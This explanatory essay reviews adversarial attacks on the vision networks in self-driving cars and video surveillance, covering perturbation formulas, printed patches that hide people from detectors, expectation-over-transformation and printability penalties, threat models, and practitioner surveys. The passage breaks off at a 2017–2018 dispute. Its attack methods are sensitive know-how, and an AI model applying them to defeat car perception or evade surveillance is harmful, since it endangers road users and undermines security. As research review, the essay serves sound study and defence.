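# Why deep networks are used in video surveillance and self-driving vehicles although they can be deliberately fooled

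## Adversarial examples, and how camera images become decisions

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, by adjusting them until the outputs agree with a large collection of labelled examples. In cars, such networks find pedestrians, lane markings and traffic signs in camera images. In video surveillance, they find people, follow them from frame to frame and compare their faces with stored photographs. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, say that automated surveillance relies heavily on deep learning, and cite a projection that there would be one billion surveillance cameras worldwide in 2021.

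People can fool these networks on purpose. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported that a change too slight for the eye to notice could make a network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly, and called the altered images adversarial examples. The car industry knows this. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht et al., 2021), co-written by employees of BMW, Volkswagen, Audi, Bosch and Continental, lists malicious inputs among the problems that make deep networks hard to use where lives are at risk.

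Over the same years, camera-based driver assistance, driverless taxis and automated video analysis came into everyday use. Developers and operators accept that deep networks can be deliberately fooled, partly because the networks outperform the alternatives and partly because of their own assumptions about attackers. Whether those assumptions are sound depends on what an attacker can do to a network and what must happen before a wrong output causes harm.

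### The definition, and a small calculation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a neural network gives a wrong output. The usual formula treats the alteration as a search problem. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), let y be its correct label, and let θ be the network's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the correct label. Training changes the weights to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a change δ to the image that makes the loss large:

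maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel, so the condition allows each pixel to change by at most ε. If the network gives a wrong output for x + δ, the attacker has an adversarial example; raising the loss is not enough if the network still gives the right label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the problem this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They intended the limit ε as a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and noted that the field needed better measures of similarity. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier fixed a wrong label in advance and looked instead for the smallest change that produces it.

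An attacker who has the weights can solve the problem approximately with the same calculus used in training. For each pixel, the gradient of the loss shows whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a single step that moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). Mądry and colleagues used many smaller steps and brought the image back inside the limit after each one, a procedure called projected gradient descent.

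A linear classifier, which has no layers, gives the simplest illustration of why such small changes can matter. Suppose it takes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, multiplies each of the 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and reports "stop sign" if the sum is above zero. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that a photograph of a stop sign scores +0.30. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record, and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, but all 10,000 together lower it by 0.39, to −0.09, so the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

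In general, n changes of size ε, acting on weights of average size m, shift the score by ε · m · n. The total shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. If each pixel in the example moved up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.004, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. Szegedy and colleagues also describe adversarial examples for deep networks as pockets among the possible images that random sampling seldom finds, so even a long ordinary test drive is a poor way to look for them.

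The calculation shows that tiny changes can suffice, but not why deep networks in particular fail. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost linearly around any given image and so inherit the weakness of linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Many deep networks divide the possible inputs into a great number of regions, and within each region the output is an exactly linear function of the input. If Goodfellow's explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should share a region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the output bent more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The gradient method still works, but that does not prove the explanation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues the work on the cause,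 for a type of network long standard in image analysis.

### Small changes everywhere, or a patch in one place

The formula above assumes that the attacker can set every pixel, which someone standing in the street cannot do. The light, the distance and the camera's electronics alter pixel values by far more than 1/255, and differently in each frame. To apply a finely tuned change to the whole image, an attacker would need to get into the connection between the camera and the computer, and with that access they could just as well freeze or replace the picture. *DPatch* (2018) points out that attacks on all pixels tend not to be feasible against web cameras and autonomous vehicles.

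A patch is an adversarial pattern that covers one area only, such as a sticker, a poster or a garment. Following *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), one can write the altered image as

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where p is the patch, m is a mask with the value 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the picture stays as it was. Inside it, the patch replaces the picture outright, and its pixels may take any value from black to white. The bounded attack thus limits how much each pixel changes and lets all of them change, whereas the patch limits how many pixels change and lets those change completely.

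In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that an attack go unnoticed, so a patch can be garish. They argued that an attacker might not care about being noticed, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and a passer-by who sees the pattern may take it for art. They also warned that a network defended against small changes to every pixel may still fail against a large change in one spot. Patches are the more relevant form of attack for cameras in public places, although a pattern that works as a computer file must still work after being printed and photographed.

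### What attackers want and what they know

The simplest networks give one label to a whole picture, but cars and surveillance systems mostly need a detector, which outputs a list of boxes, each with a label ("person", "car", "stop sign") and a confidence score. Software then discards boxes that score below a threshold. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real object or person, for example by pushing the score below the threshold. An appearing attack makes the system detect something that is not there. Some attacks do both, such as one that makes a detector report a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In face recognition, the corresponding attacks let a person avoid being recognized or pass for a particular other person.

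Attackers also differ in what they know about the target. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) uses the standard terms, white-box and black-box. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole target network, including its weights, and can compute gradients on it directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge. One option is then to send the system many inputs and adjust the pattern according to the outputs. This is practical against an online service but much less so against a stranger's car, which doesn't display confidence scores to people on the pavement. The other option is a black-box transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the pattern on a substitute network and hopes that it also works on the target.

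Szegedy and colleagues found that the same altered image could mislead networks with different numbers of layers, and even networks trained on different photographs. A manufacturer who keeps a network's weights secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. How much harder has to be measured for each product.

A threat model states what a claim of danger or safety assumes about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities as its usual parts, and argues that without them a claim to have defended a network is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, no network could withstand an attacker who may change an image without limit, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a tree. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, classifies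 attacks by similar criteria, and also by the stage of learning at which they take place. Adversarial examples target a network in use and leave the network itself unchanged, unlike attacks that corrupt the training data.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes an attacker's knowledge, which is what he has access to or information about, from his capability, which is what he can alter. It observes that research often treats each item of knowledge or capability as either present or absent. Real attackers fall in between. A thief, for example, may know a camera's brand but not its software version. For systems that watch the physical world, *Physical AI* (2026) adds how close the attacker must come and how long the attack must last, and cautions against comparing success rates from different threat models.

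A usable threat model for a camera in a street or on a car has to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, skill and budget. For example, a burglar who wants to cross one yard unseen at night does not know which detector processes the camera's images and cannot touch the video cable. He can have a shirt printed, and he gets a single attempt. A researcher who has the detector's weights and can try a thousand versions of the shirt in a laboratory fits a different threat model. Her success rate is closer to an upper limit on the burglar's than to an estimate of it, which makes it useful to an engineer who wants to know the worst case.

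### From camera to brake pedal

In a self-driving car, the network an attacker targets is one of several stages. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, divide the software into perception, planning and control, each with its own parts.

The cameras deliver a stream of images, often tens per second. A detector processes each image and outputs boxes around objects such as cyclists and traffic lights. It typically works on single images, so it keeps no record of where a cyclist was a moment earlier. A tracker therefore links the detections over time. It predicts where each known object should appear in the next image and matches the new boxes to these predictions, which lets it follow each object's position and speed. Designers usually require several matching detections before the tracker adds a new object, and several missed ones before it drops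 an old object, because detectors frequently make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them.

Sensor fusion combines the output of the camera and other sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar does so with radio waves. Neither depends on the colours and textures that a camera network uses, so either may detect a truck that the network has missed. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note, however, that Tesla uses neither and relies on several cameras.

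The planner uses the estimate to forecast how other road users will move, then selects a path and a speed that obey the traffic rules. The control software turns the path into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes. Some newer designs, called end-to-end systems, merge these stages into one network that turns images into a path or a steering command. Such a system may have no separate list of objects for other software to check.

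The last stage may or may not involve a person. The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from level 0, where the human does all the driving, to level 5, where the vehicle can drive anywhere a human could. Two of these levels matter most for attacks.

- At level 2 the system steers and controls the speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct any mistake. Motorway assistants that hold the lane and the distance to the car ahead are of this kind, and so are some more ambitious systems that also handle city streets.
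- At level 4 the system does all of the driving within set limits, such as a mapped city area or fair weather, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself when something goes wrong. Driverless taxis operate at this level. The company may employ remote staff who help when a vehicle is stuck, but nobody supervises it second by second.

At level 3, between levels 2 and 4, the system drives in limited conditions and a person must take over on request. If a level 2 car fails to detect a stop sign, an attentive driver sees the sign and brakes. A level 2 design therefore relies on the driver as a safeguard against attacks, even if its makers never considered attacks, and this safeguard works only while the driver is paying attention. A level 4 vehicle can't count on a driver to catch such errors, so its safety has to come from the other stages.

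### From camera to alarm

A surveillance system starts in the same way, with a camera, a detector that finds people or vehicles, and a tracker that follows each one through the picture. Large sites have many cameras, so a person one camera misses may appear on another from a different angle.

The next step depends on the system's purpose. To identify someone, the system uses another network to convert an image of the person's face into a list of numbers, designed so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. The software compares the new list with those of people on a watch list and reports a match if two are similar enough. Other systems match a person's clothing or gait, or use a network to recognise actions such as a fall or a fight. Many simple installations only detect whether a person is present.

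An alert rule then selects the events a person should review. It might raise an alarm when anyone stays in a loading bay for more than a minute after closing time, or when a face matches the watch list above a set score. Finally, an operator looks at the clip and decides whether to send a guard, call the police or dismiss the alarm. In some installations nobody watches live, and investigators search the recordings later.

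A surveillance operator who handles only alarms sees only what the network and the alert rule have passed on, so human review is a much stronger check on false alarms than on missed intruders. If an appearing attack triggers a false alarm, the operator can look at the picture and dismiss it. If a hiding attack succeeds, there is no alarm, and the intruder goes unnoticed unless somebody happens to be watching the live picture. A driver, by contrast, sees the road directly and can notice what the car's network has missed.

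### An error in one network and a failure of the system

Many stages follow the detector, so researchers can measure an attack's success at two points. Component-level success is the share of images on which the attacked network makes a mistake. System-level success is the share of trials in which the whole system does the wrong thing, such as driving past a stop line or failing to raise an alarm.

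Whether an attack that fools the detector in half of all images also makes the tracker lose the object depends on how the misses are distributed. Suppose a camera delivers 30 images a second, a tracker drops an object after 30 images in a row without a detection, and an attack makes the detector miss a stop sign in half of all images. If the misses fell at random, the chance that any given run of 30 images contained no detection would be 0.5 to the power of 30, or about one in a billion, and the tracker would almost never lose the sign. In reality the misses are not random, because consecutive images look nearly alike, and a patch that works from one distance and angle will probably work in the next image too. The same 50 per cent could be one unbroken series of misses over the last thirty metres before the junction. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers that stretch in about two seconds,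 and the tracker would drop the sign halfway along it. *AdvScene* (2026) argues for this reason that the risk from a patch depends on whether it keeps working as viewpoint, distance and scene change, not on a single successful prediction.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues are less reassured by the later stages. They argue that a perception error rarely stays isolated, because planning and control use perception's output with little or no human oversight, and that sensor fusion or path planning can even amplify the error. This is plausible for an end-to-end design, and for an appearing attack in which a brief false obstacle is enough to make a car brake hard. It is less obvious for a hiding attack on a car with a tracker that is slow to drop objects, a lidar and an alert driver. How often an error in one network causes the whole system to fail depends on the particular system, so that rate has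 to be measured in trials of the complete vehicle or the complete alarm chain.

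## The reasons developers and operators give

Developers and operators seldom explain in one place why they use networks that other people can fool. Their reasons appear in engineering papers, interviews with the trade press, analyses of cost and surveys of staff. Together they make an argument with five premises:

1. Patterns that work in the laboratory fail on the road or in the street.
2. The rest of the system absorbs a network's errors.
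3. Few people have the access, skill and motive to attack, and those who do have easier means.
4. The benefit exceeds the expected loss, and no substitute performs as well.
5. A human or the law catches what remains.

The argument depends on comparing benefit with loss, and the other premises are reasons to think the loss is small. They need not all be true. For example, if printed patterns did work outdoors, a company could still argue that the tracker, the driver and the small number of attackers keep the loss small.

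### A printed patch and a vendor's reply

Three researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium used a printed colour patch to hide people from a detector. SecurityInfoWatch's *Researchers hack AI video analytics with color printout*, an article for the security industry, reports what one of the researchers said about the patch's limits and how a vendor responded.

The researcher, Wiebe Van Ranst, said that the patch worked only when it faced the camera, and that too much rotation or change of scale could make it fail. An attacker would also need the weights of the target detector, in this case the publicly available YOLOv2, and would have to generate a new patch for every configuration. These are serious obstacles for a burglar, but they apply to this one method, and Van Ranst said that the group was already looking for patches that fool several detectors at once and for patterns that cover a whole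 T-shirt.

The vendor was Vintra, which develops video analytics. Its chief executive, Brent Boekestein, welcomed the research and saw it as a reason to prefer proprietary models to public ones such as YOLOv2. Proprietary models "serve as a barrier", he said, because they make it harder for bad actors to obtain a model and learn how to defeat it. He mentioned no test of Vintra's own detector against patches. Van Ranst also advised companies to keep their weights private, but only as a first step. If that was not enough, he suggested retraining the detector on pictures of people holding such patches.

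Secrecy makes attacks less successful. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, cites research in which attacks built with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for white-box attacks, which are built with full knowledge. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who can make several attempts could still succeed.

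It is hard to judge from the research literature whether laboratory attacks generally fail outdoors, because many attacks have not been tried there. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. In 80 per cent of them, the researchers experimented on benchmarks, which are standard data sets, and not on working products.

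### What Bosch's engineers wrote

Four people who worked on automated driving at Bosch, a car-parts supplier, have given a more detailed account. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) sets out what a developer must deal with before releasing a vehicle that relies on deep networks to perceive its surroundings.

Their reason for using such networks was that a network can learn from examples, whereas nobody can specify every form a pedestrian may take in an image, so no rule-based program would always recognise one. However, they thought safety concerns were the main reason vehicles, robots and drones did not yet use deep learning on a large scale.

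Willers and colleagues describe how a weakness becomes a danger. A safety concern is an underlying issue, such as training pictures that don't represent real traffic. It can cause a functional insufficiency in the network, such as poor detection of pedestrians in fog. A triggering event, such as a foggy morning, then leads to a wrong output, which may make the car behave dangerously. In these terms, an adversarial patch is a triggering event that someone has created on purpose.

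The paper lists nine safety concerns, including changes in the world after training, rare but critical situations, poor labels, and performance measures that leave out safety. Adversarial examples come under only one of them, the brittleness of networks, which also covers noise, bad weather, and shifted or rotated images.

According to Willers and colleagues, a developer must choose a threat model before choosing a defence. No standard prescribed one, so the developer had to choose it case by case and justify it. Willers and colleagues say a developer can probably neglect attacks that change pixel values in an image the car's camera has already recorded. The attacker would need access to the pixel buffer, the memory that holds the image. They argue that such an attack does not scale well because the attacker has to hack into the vehicle itself.

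Willers and colleagues take the opposite view of patches. They say that stickers on objects, or on the camera itself, do scale well, because the attacker changes the surroundings and needn't hack anything. One sticker on a road sign is in view of every car that passes. But scaling here refers to the attacker's effort per vehicle, not the chance of success. The passing cars run different networks, so the sticker affects all of them only if it transfers from one network to another.

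Researchers at Bosch give qualified support to the premise that the rest of the system absorbs errors. They write that if a detector misses an object in a single image, tracking or a plausibility check can compensate, since a pedestrian will probably not disappear within a few milliseconds. A miss in several consecutive images is much more severe. They add that a car driving at 30 kilometres an hour can safely overlook a pedestrian 500 metres away. They made these points to argue for better measures of performance, not to show that a car can withstand an attack. Their reasoning applies to scattered misses, but a patch that keeps fooling the detector as the car approaches causes the consecutive misses they warn about.

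In 2020, a developer who had chosen a threat model had few defences to choose from. Researchers had broken several published defences soon after they appeared. Willers and colleagues knew of only two approaches that were accepted as having some effect, which were training on adversarial examples and a slower form of training that comes with a mathematical guarantee. A second network could watch for attacks, but an attacker might fool that one too. Willers and colleagues also did not say how much mitigation is enough, because in many cases nobody can calculate the threshold at which a network counts as safe. An engineer who followed all their advice would still have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

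### Access, skill and motive

Raff and colleagues, who come from two companies and a university, make the fullest case that attackers are scarce. They sort attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows. In white-box evasion, an attacker who knows everything about a company's system alters an input to fool the finished network. They call this "impractical" because such an attacker probably has easier ways to do harm. For example, an attacker who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can alter the medical record instead of the scan.

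Apruzzese and colleagues quote a similar argument from Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. In his view, the expensive part of cybercrime is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than calculating an adversarial example. This applies to criminals who attack thousands of computers for profit, but a person who wants to cross one yard unseen or cause one crash doesn't need such a tool.

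Raff and colleagues do call evasion "realistic" when the attacker knows little or only part of the system. They consider computer vision especially exposed because many developers start from the same publicly available networks. They have in mind an attacker who can send inputs to an online service and see the results, which is hardly possible with a stranger's car. But some products have public source code, and Apruzzese and colleagues list OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, among them.

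### Benefit and expected loss

Raff and colleagues also put the comparison of costs into a formula. They compare an ordinary network with a robust one, which is harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. The two are equally good when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Here A is the ordinary network's accuracy on normal inputs, z is how much lower the robust network's accuracy is, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. The left side is the expected cost per input of the ordinary network, which fails on every attack and at the rate 1 − A on normal inputs. The right side is the same cost for the robust network, which fails at the rate 1 − A + z on both.

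If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to z = A · p. Suppose the ordinary network is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks. The robust network is then worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05 per cent accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. The extra cost of training a robust network makes it even less attractive. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one.

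The result depends heavily on how common attacks are and how much harm a successful one does compared with an ordinary error. If only one input in a million is an attack, the permissible loss of accuracy falls to about 0.0001 percentage points, so almost no robust network would be worth using. If each successful attack also does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary error, the permissible loss rises to about 0.1 percentage points. Raff and colleagues inferred these values for each type of attack from scenarios and their own judgement, and did not measure them.

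They acknowledge that accidental errors and those an attacker causes can differ greatly in the harm they do, and give the example of a fraudster who moves a loan out of the lender's reach. For a car, a missed stop sign is equally dangerous whether glare or a patch caused the miss, although an attacker can pick the worst junction. In surveillance, most of the people a camera overlooks by accident are harmless, but someone who deliberately hides from it is quite likely to be the intruder it was installed to find. The assumption of equal harm is therefore much less plausible for surveillance cameras than for cars.

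The formula compares two networks, so it can show that the drawbacks of robustness outweigh its benefits, but not that a company should use a network in the first place. That would require comparing the network with whatever would replace it. The Bosch researchers argue that rules cannot describe a pedestrian. In the article on the KU Leuven patch, the journalist Joel Griffin writes that the older, rule-based video analytics "largely overpromised and under-delivered". Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with a measurement.

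Raff and colleagues also make exceptions to their advice for governments and their suppliers, for targets that offer attackers a high reward, and for companies whose models go into other companies' products. In these cases they recommend a risk assessment, and robust models where the risk is highest. The exceptions would cover a police force that runs face recognition and, it seems, a supplier that sells one detector to several car makers. They argue that other companies should also plan for robustness in the long term, because adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in as conventional security improves.

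### The driver, the guard and the law

Engineers can design the car to use the human driver as a backup. Willers and colleagues explain that if a network reliably indicated when its output was doubtful, the car could rely more on other sensors, make an emergency manoeuvre or hand over to the driver. They list the lack of such reliable confidence scores as a separate safety concern. Networks tend to be overconfident, and a common type can report arbitrarily high confidence for images unlike anything in its training data. A patch could thus cause the network to give a wrong output with high confidence, and the car would not hand over to the driver.

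For surveillance, Raff and colleagues discuss a printed sticker on a hat that interferes with face recognition. They suggest that staff could crop the sticker out of the picture, and that such a conspicuous object might draw more attention to its wearer than an ordinary face would. These safeguards work where somebody looks at the picture, for instance at a staffed entrance, but not where the operator sees only alarms.

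The claim that the law deters attackers or compensates victims has less support. Raff and colleagues list the risk of legal action among the disadvantages of copying a company's model. They also discuss liability for attacks in general, and write that current law offers some possible recourse but no clear answers.

### What surveys of practitioners found

Surveys give some idea of how common the views in engineering papers are among people who build machine-learning systems. The early results are now mainly of historical interest. In a 2020 study of 28 organisations by Kumar and others, as summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues, most participants did not know how to respond to questions about attacks and worried mainly about poisoning, the corruption of training data. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

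"I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems", a 2021 survey by Boenisch and others, found that awareness of security was low overall. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) explains this by saying that practitioners put functionality first. It gives the number of survey participants as 72, while *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) gives it as 83.

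Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups in more depth. They asked each participant to describe and draw a machine-learning project, add possible threats, and then consider several specific attacks. Seven of the 15 doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability. One, who worked in medicine, said, "I'm not sure what the benefit is for whoever is trying to do that." Four regarded the problem as somebody else's responsibility, such as the client's or another team's. Nine believed they already used techniques that worked as defences.

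Several participants used some of these techniques, such as having people check data or retraining models regularly, to improve performance and did not think of them as protection. Many also confused attacks on a neural network with ordinary computer break-ins. One began to answer a question about adversarial examples and ended up talking about access keys. Two of the 15 participants worked in computer vision and none in the car industry. Bieringer and colleagues had also approached two large multinational companies, but both declined after internal risk assessments.

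The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues reached 139 practitioners. About half (49.6 per cent) rated the chance of an attack on their AI systems within twelve months as low or very low, and 17.2 per cent rated it as high or very high. When the researchers asked about security challenges without naming any attack, evasion came up three times. They then gave a two-sentence description of evasion and asked why it was or was not relevant. The reasons for dismissing it resemble the premises listed above:

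| Reason for considering evasion irrelevant | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attacker could not get at the input data | 11 |
| The attack did not fit the participant's application | 10 |
| Attackers would lack the motivation | 7 |
| The organisation already had a defence | 4 |
| The attack was hard to carry out | 3 |

The most frequent reason does not apply to cameras in public places. A hospital or a bank can control who sends data to its model, but anybody can step in front of a street camera or put up a poster beside a road. Five other replies were about training data, which evasion does not alter. Participants who knew more about attacks on machine learning also tended to be more concerned about them, so unfamiliarity probably explains some of the lack of concern. Two participants reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that had led to dangerous path planning, but doubted that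 anybody had caused the errors on purpose.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners in 2023 about what outsiders could access. In 4.1 per cent of cases, an outsider could both obtain the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. In 34.6 per cent, an outsider had enough access for attacks that do not require the model itself. This supports the view that published attacks often assume too much access.

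A street camera is most like the 7.4 per cent of systems where outsiders could submit inputs but could not see the training data, the model or the outputs. An attacker in that position has to develop the attack on a substitute network and rely on it also working on the real one. The researchers say this kind of transfer needs more study. Only 9.2 per cent of the participants, or about 25 people, worked for car makers or their suppliers.

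More recent work reports much the same. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites earlier studies finding that awareness is generally low and that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, while most research on attacks deals with evasion. Even practitioners who know the risks struggle to evaluate their own systems.

Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Concern about attacks was associated with education in security but not with education in machine learning. Of the eight participants who had experience with neural networks, only four saw possible security problems in convolutional networks, the type long standard in image analysis. These results are only suggestive because the sample was so small.

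None of these surveys was designed to represent people who develop cars or video analytics. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) reports interviews with developers of car perception software in Sweden, but the interviews focused on requirements and engineering practice, not attacks.

### Accepting a risk and overlooking it

A company that has knowingly accepted a risk can name the attack, state its assumptions about the attacker, and explain why it considers the remaining danger tolerable. One participant in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues came close to this. He worked in cybersecurity and said that his company had designed its system with full knowledge of the standard attacks, and that it relied on monitoring and vigilance because perfect security did not exist. Most of the other participants showed no such understanding.

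The reasons that Grosse and colleagues collected are weaker evidence of deliberate decisions than they may seem. Participants gave them after reading a short description of an attack that some may never have thought about before. A sensible reason given in a questionnaire does not show that the company weighed the risk before releasing its product. Across machine learning as a whole, the surveys suggest inattention more than considered acceptance of the risk.

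Ignorance is a less likely explanation in the car industry, at least among specialists. The Bosch researchers discussed patches in detail in 2020. About a month earlier, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2019) included security limitations in its review of safety techniques. Three of its four authors worked at NVIDIA, which makes computer chips for vehicles. Employees of several car makers and suppliers also contributed to the 2021 survey by Houben and colleagues. In video analytics, Boekestein's reply shows that at least one chief executive knew about patches and argued that his product was safer.

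A developer can know about an attack without having decided to accept the risk. Willers and colleagues ask developers to choose and defend a threat model for each case, but their paper does not do this for any Bosch product. Boekestein named only one barrier, the secrecy of the model, and did not estimate how often an attack would get past it.

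## From a computed pattern to a printed one

The first premise in the argument for deployment is that patterns that work in the laboratory fail on the road or in the street. Attackers do face a real difficulty there. An attacker computes a pattern as exact pixel values, but the network receives a photograph of a printed copy, taken from wherever the camera is. The pattern must still fool the network despite the changes introduced by printing and photographing it.

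### What a pattern must survive

Printing changes the pattern's colours, because a printer can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) found that even the same commercial process gave different colours from one print to the next. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an imperfect sensor may fail to register very small changes, which limits how inconspicuous a physical pattern can be.

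The camera then captures less of the pattern's detail as distance increases. Suppose an object one metre wide, seen from one metre away, would span 1,000 pixels in the camera's image. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide would span 75 pixels at 10 metres but only 15 at 50 metres. A 2-centimetre-wide detail of the pattern would span two pixels at 10 metres but less than half a pixel at 50 metres, so the camera would blend it with the colours around it.

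What is left of the pattern looks narrower from the side and blurs as the car moves. If the car in this example drives at 50 kilometres an hour and its camera exposes each image for a hundredth of a second, a sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side shifts by about four pixels during the exposure. That is enough to blur the 2-centimetre details.

The camera also processes the image before the network receives it. It sets the exposure and colour balance to suit the whole scene, so the same print can look bright in one image and dull in the next. The lens bends straight lines, and software resizes the image to the size the network requires. The attacker does not control these changes, the weather or what is behind the sign.

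### Expectation over transformation

The method that made printed attacks workable builds these disturbances into the search for the pattern. Athalye and colleagues named it expectation over transformation. Instead of looking for a pattern that fools the network in one image, the attacker looks for one that fools it on average over many simulated views:

maximise E[ log P(y\* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T

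In this formula, x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and y\* is the wrong label the attacker wants. A transformation t turns the image into what the network might receive, for example by shrinking, rotating or darkening it. T describes which transformations can occur and how likely each one is, and E is the average over all of them. P(y\* | t(x′)) is the probability the network assigns to the wrong label for the transformed image. Maximising its logarithm is the same as minimising the usual loss for that label. The second term penalises the visible difference d between the altered and original images after the same transformation, and λ is the weight of this penalty.

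Averaging changes which pattern the attacker chooses. Suppose the sign is equally likely to appear at any of three distances. One pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 at the middle distance but only 0.05 at the other two. Another gives it 0.6 at all three. Leaving the penalty aside, the average logarithm of this probability is about −2.0 for the first pattern and −0.5 for the second. The attacker therefore chooses the second, although the first works much better at the middle distance.

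Because no computer can average over every possible view, the program draws a new random batch of views at each step of the search and follows the average gradient over them. The same approach works for solid objects. Each pixel in a computer-drawn view is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface, plus a constant, so the program can compute a gradient for the surface pattern too.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a widely used image classifier to which they had full access. They altered 1,000 photographs to make the classifier report a randomly chosen wrong label for each, and it reported that label in 96.4 per cent of simulated views on average. They then had two objects 3D-printed, a turtle with a surface pattern meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball with one meant to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier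 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10.

This robustness makes the pattern more visible. Athalye and colleagues found that the wider the range of views, the larger the change an attacker generally needs. The attacker also has to guess the range in advance. Eykholt and colleagues doubted that simulated views capture every physical effect, so they added real photographs of road signs at different distances, at different angles and in different light. Their objective has further terms:

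minimise λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y\*) ]

The last term is again an expected loss. J is the loss of the network f for the wrong label y\*, and xᵢ is one of the photographs or a simulated variation of one. The mask M confines the change δ to chosen parts of the sign, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the change to match the sign in each image. The first term keeps the change small.

NPS stands for non-printability score, a penalty that Sharif and others had devised for printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, the program multiplies together its distances from all the colours the printer can produce. It adds up these products to get the score. If a colour matches a printable one exactly, one of its distances is zero, and so is its product. Colours the printer can't match raise the score, so the search avoids them.

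A penalty for roughness is also common. *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) uses total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalty favours broad areas of similar colour, which print better than fine speckle and are more likely to survive distance and blur.

### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

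When Athalye and Eykholt began this work, it was unclear whether a printed pattern could threaten a moving car. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that it probably could not, because a car sees a sign from many distances and an altered sign would fool it from only a few.

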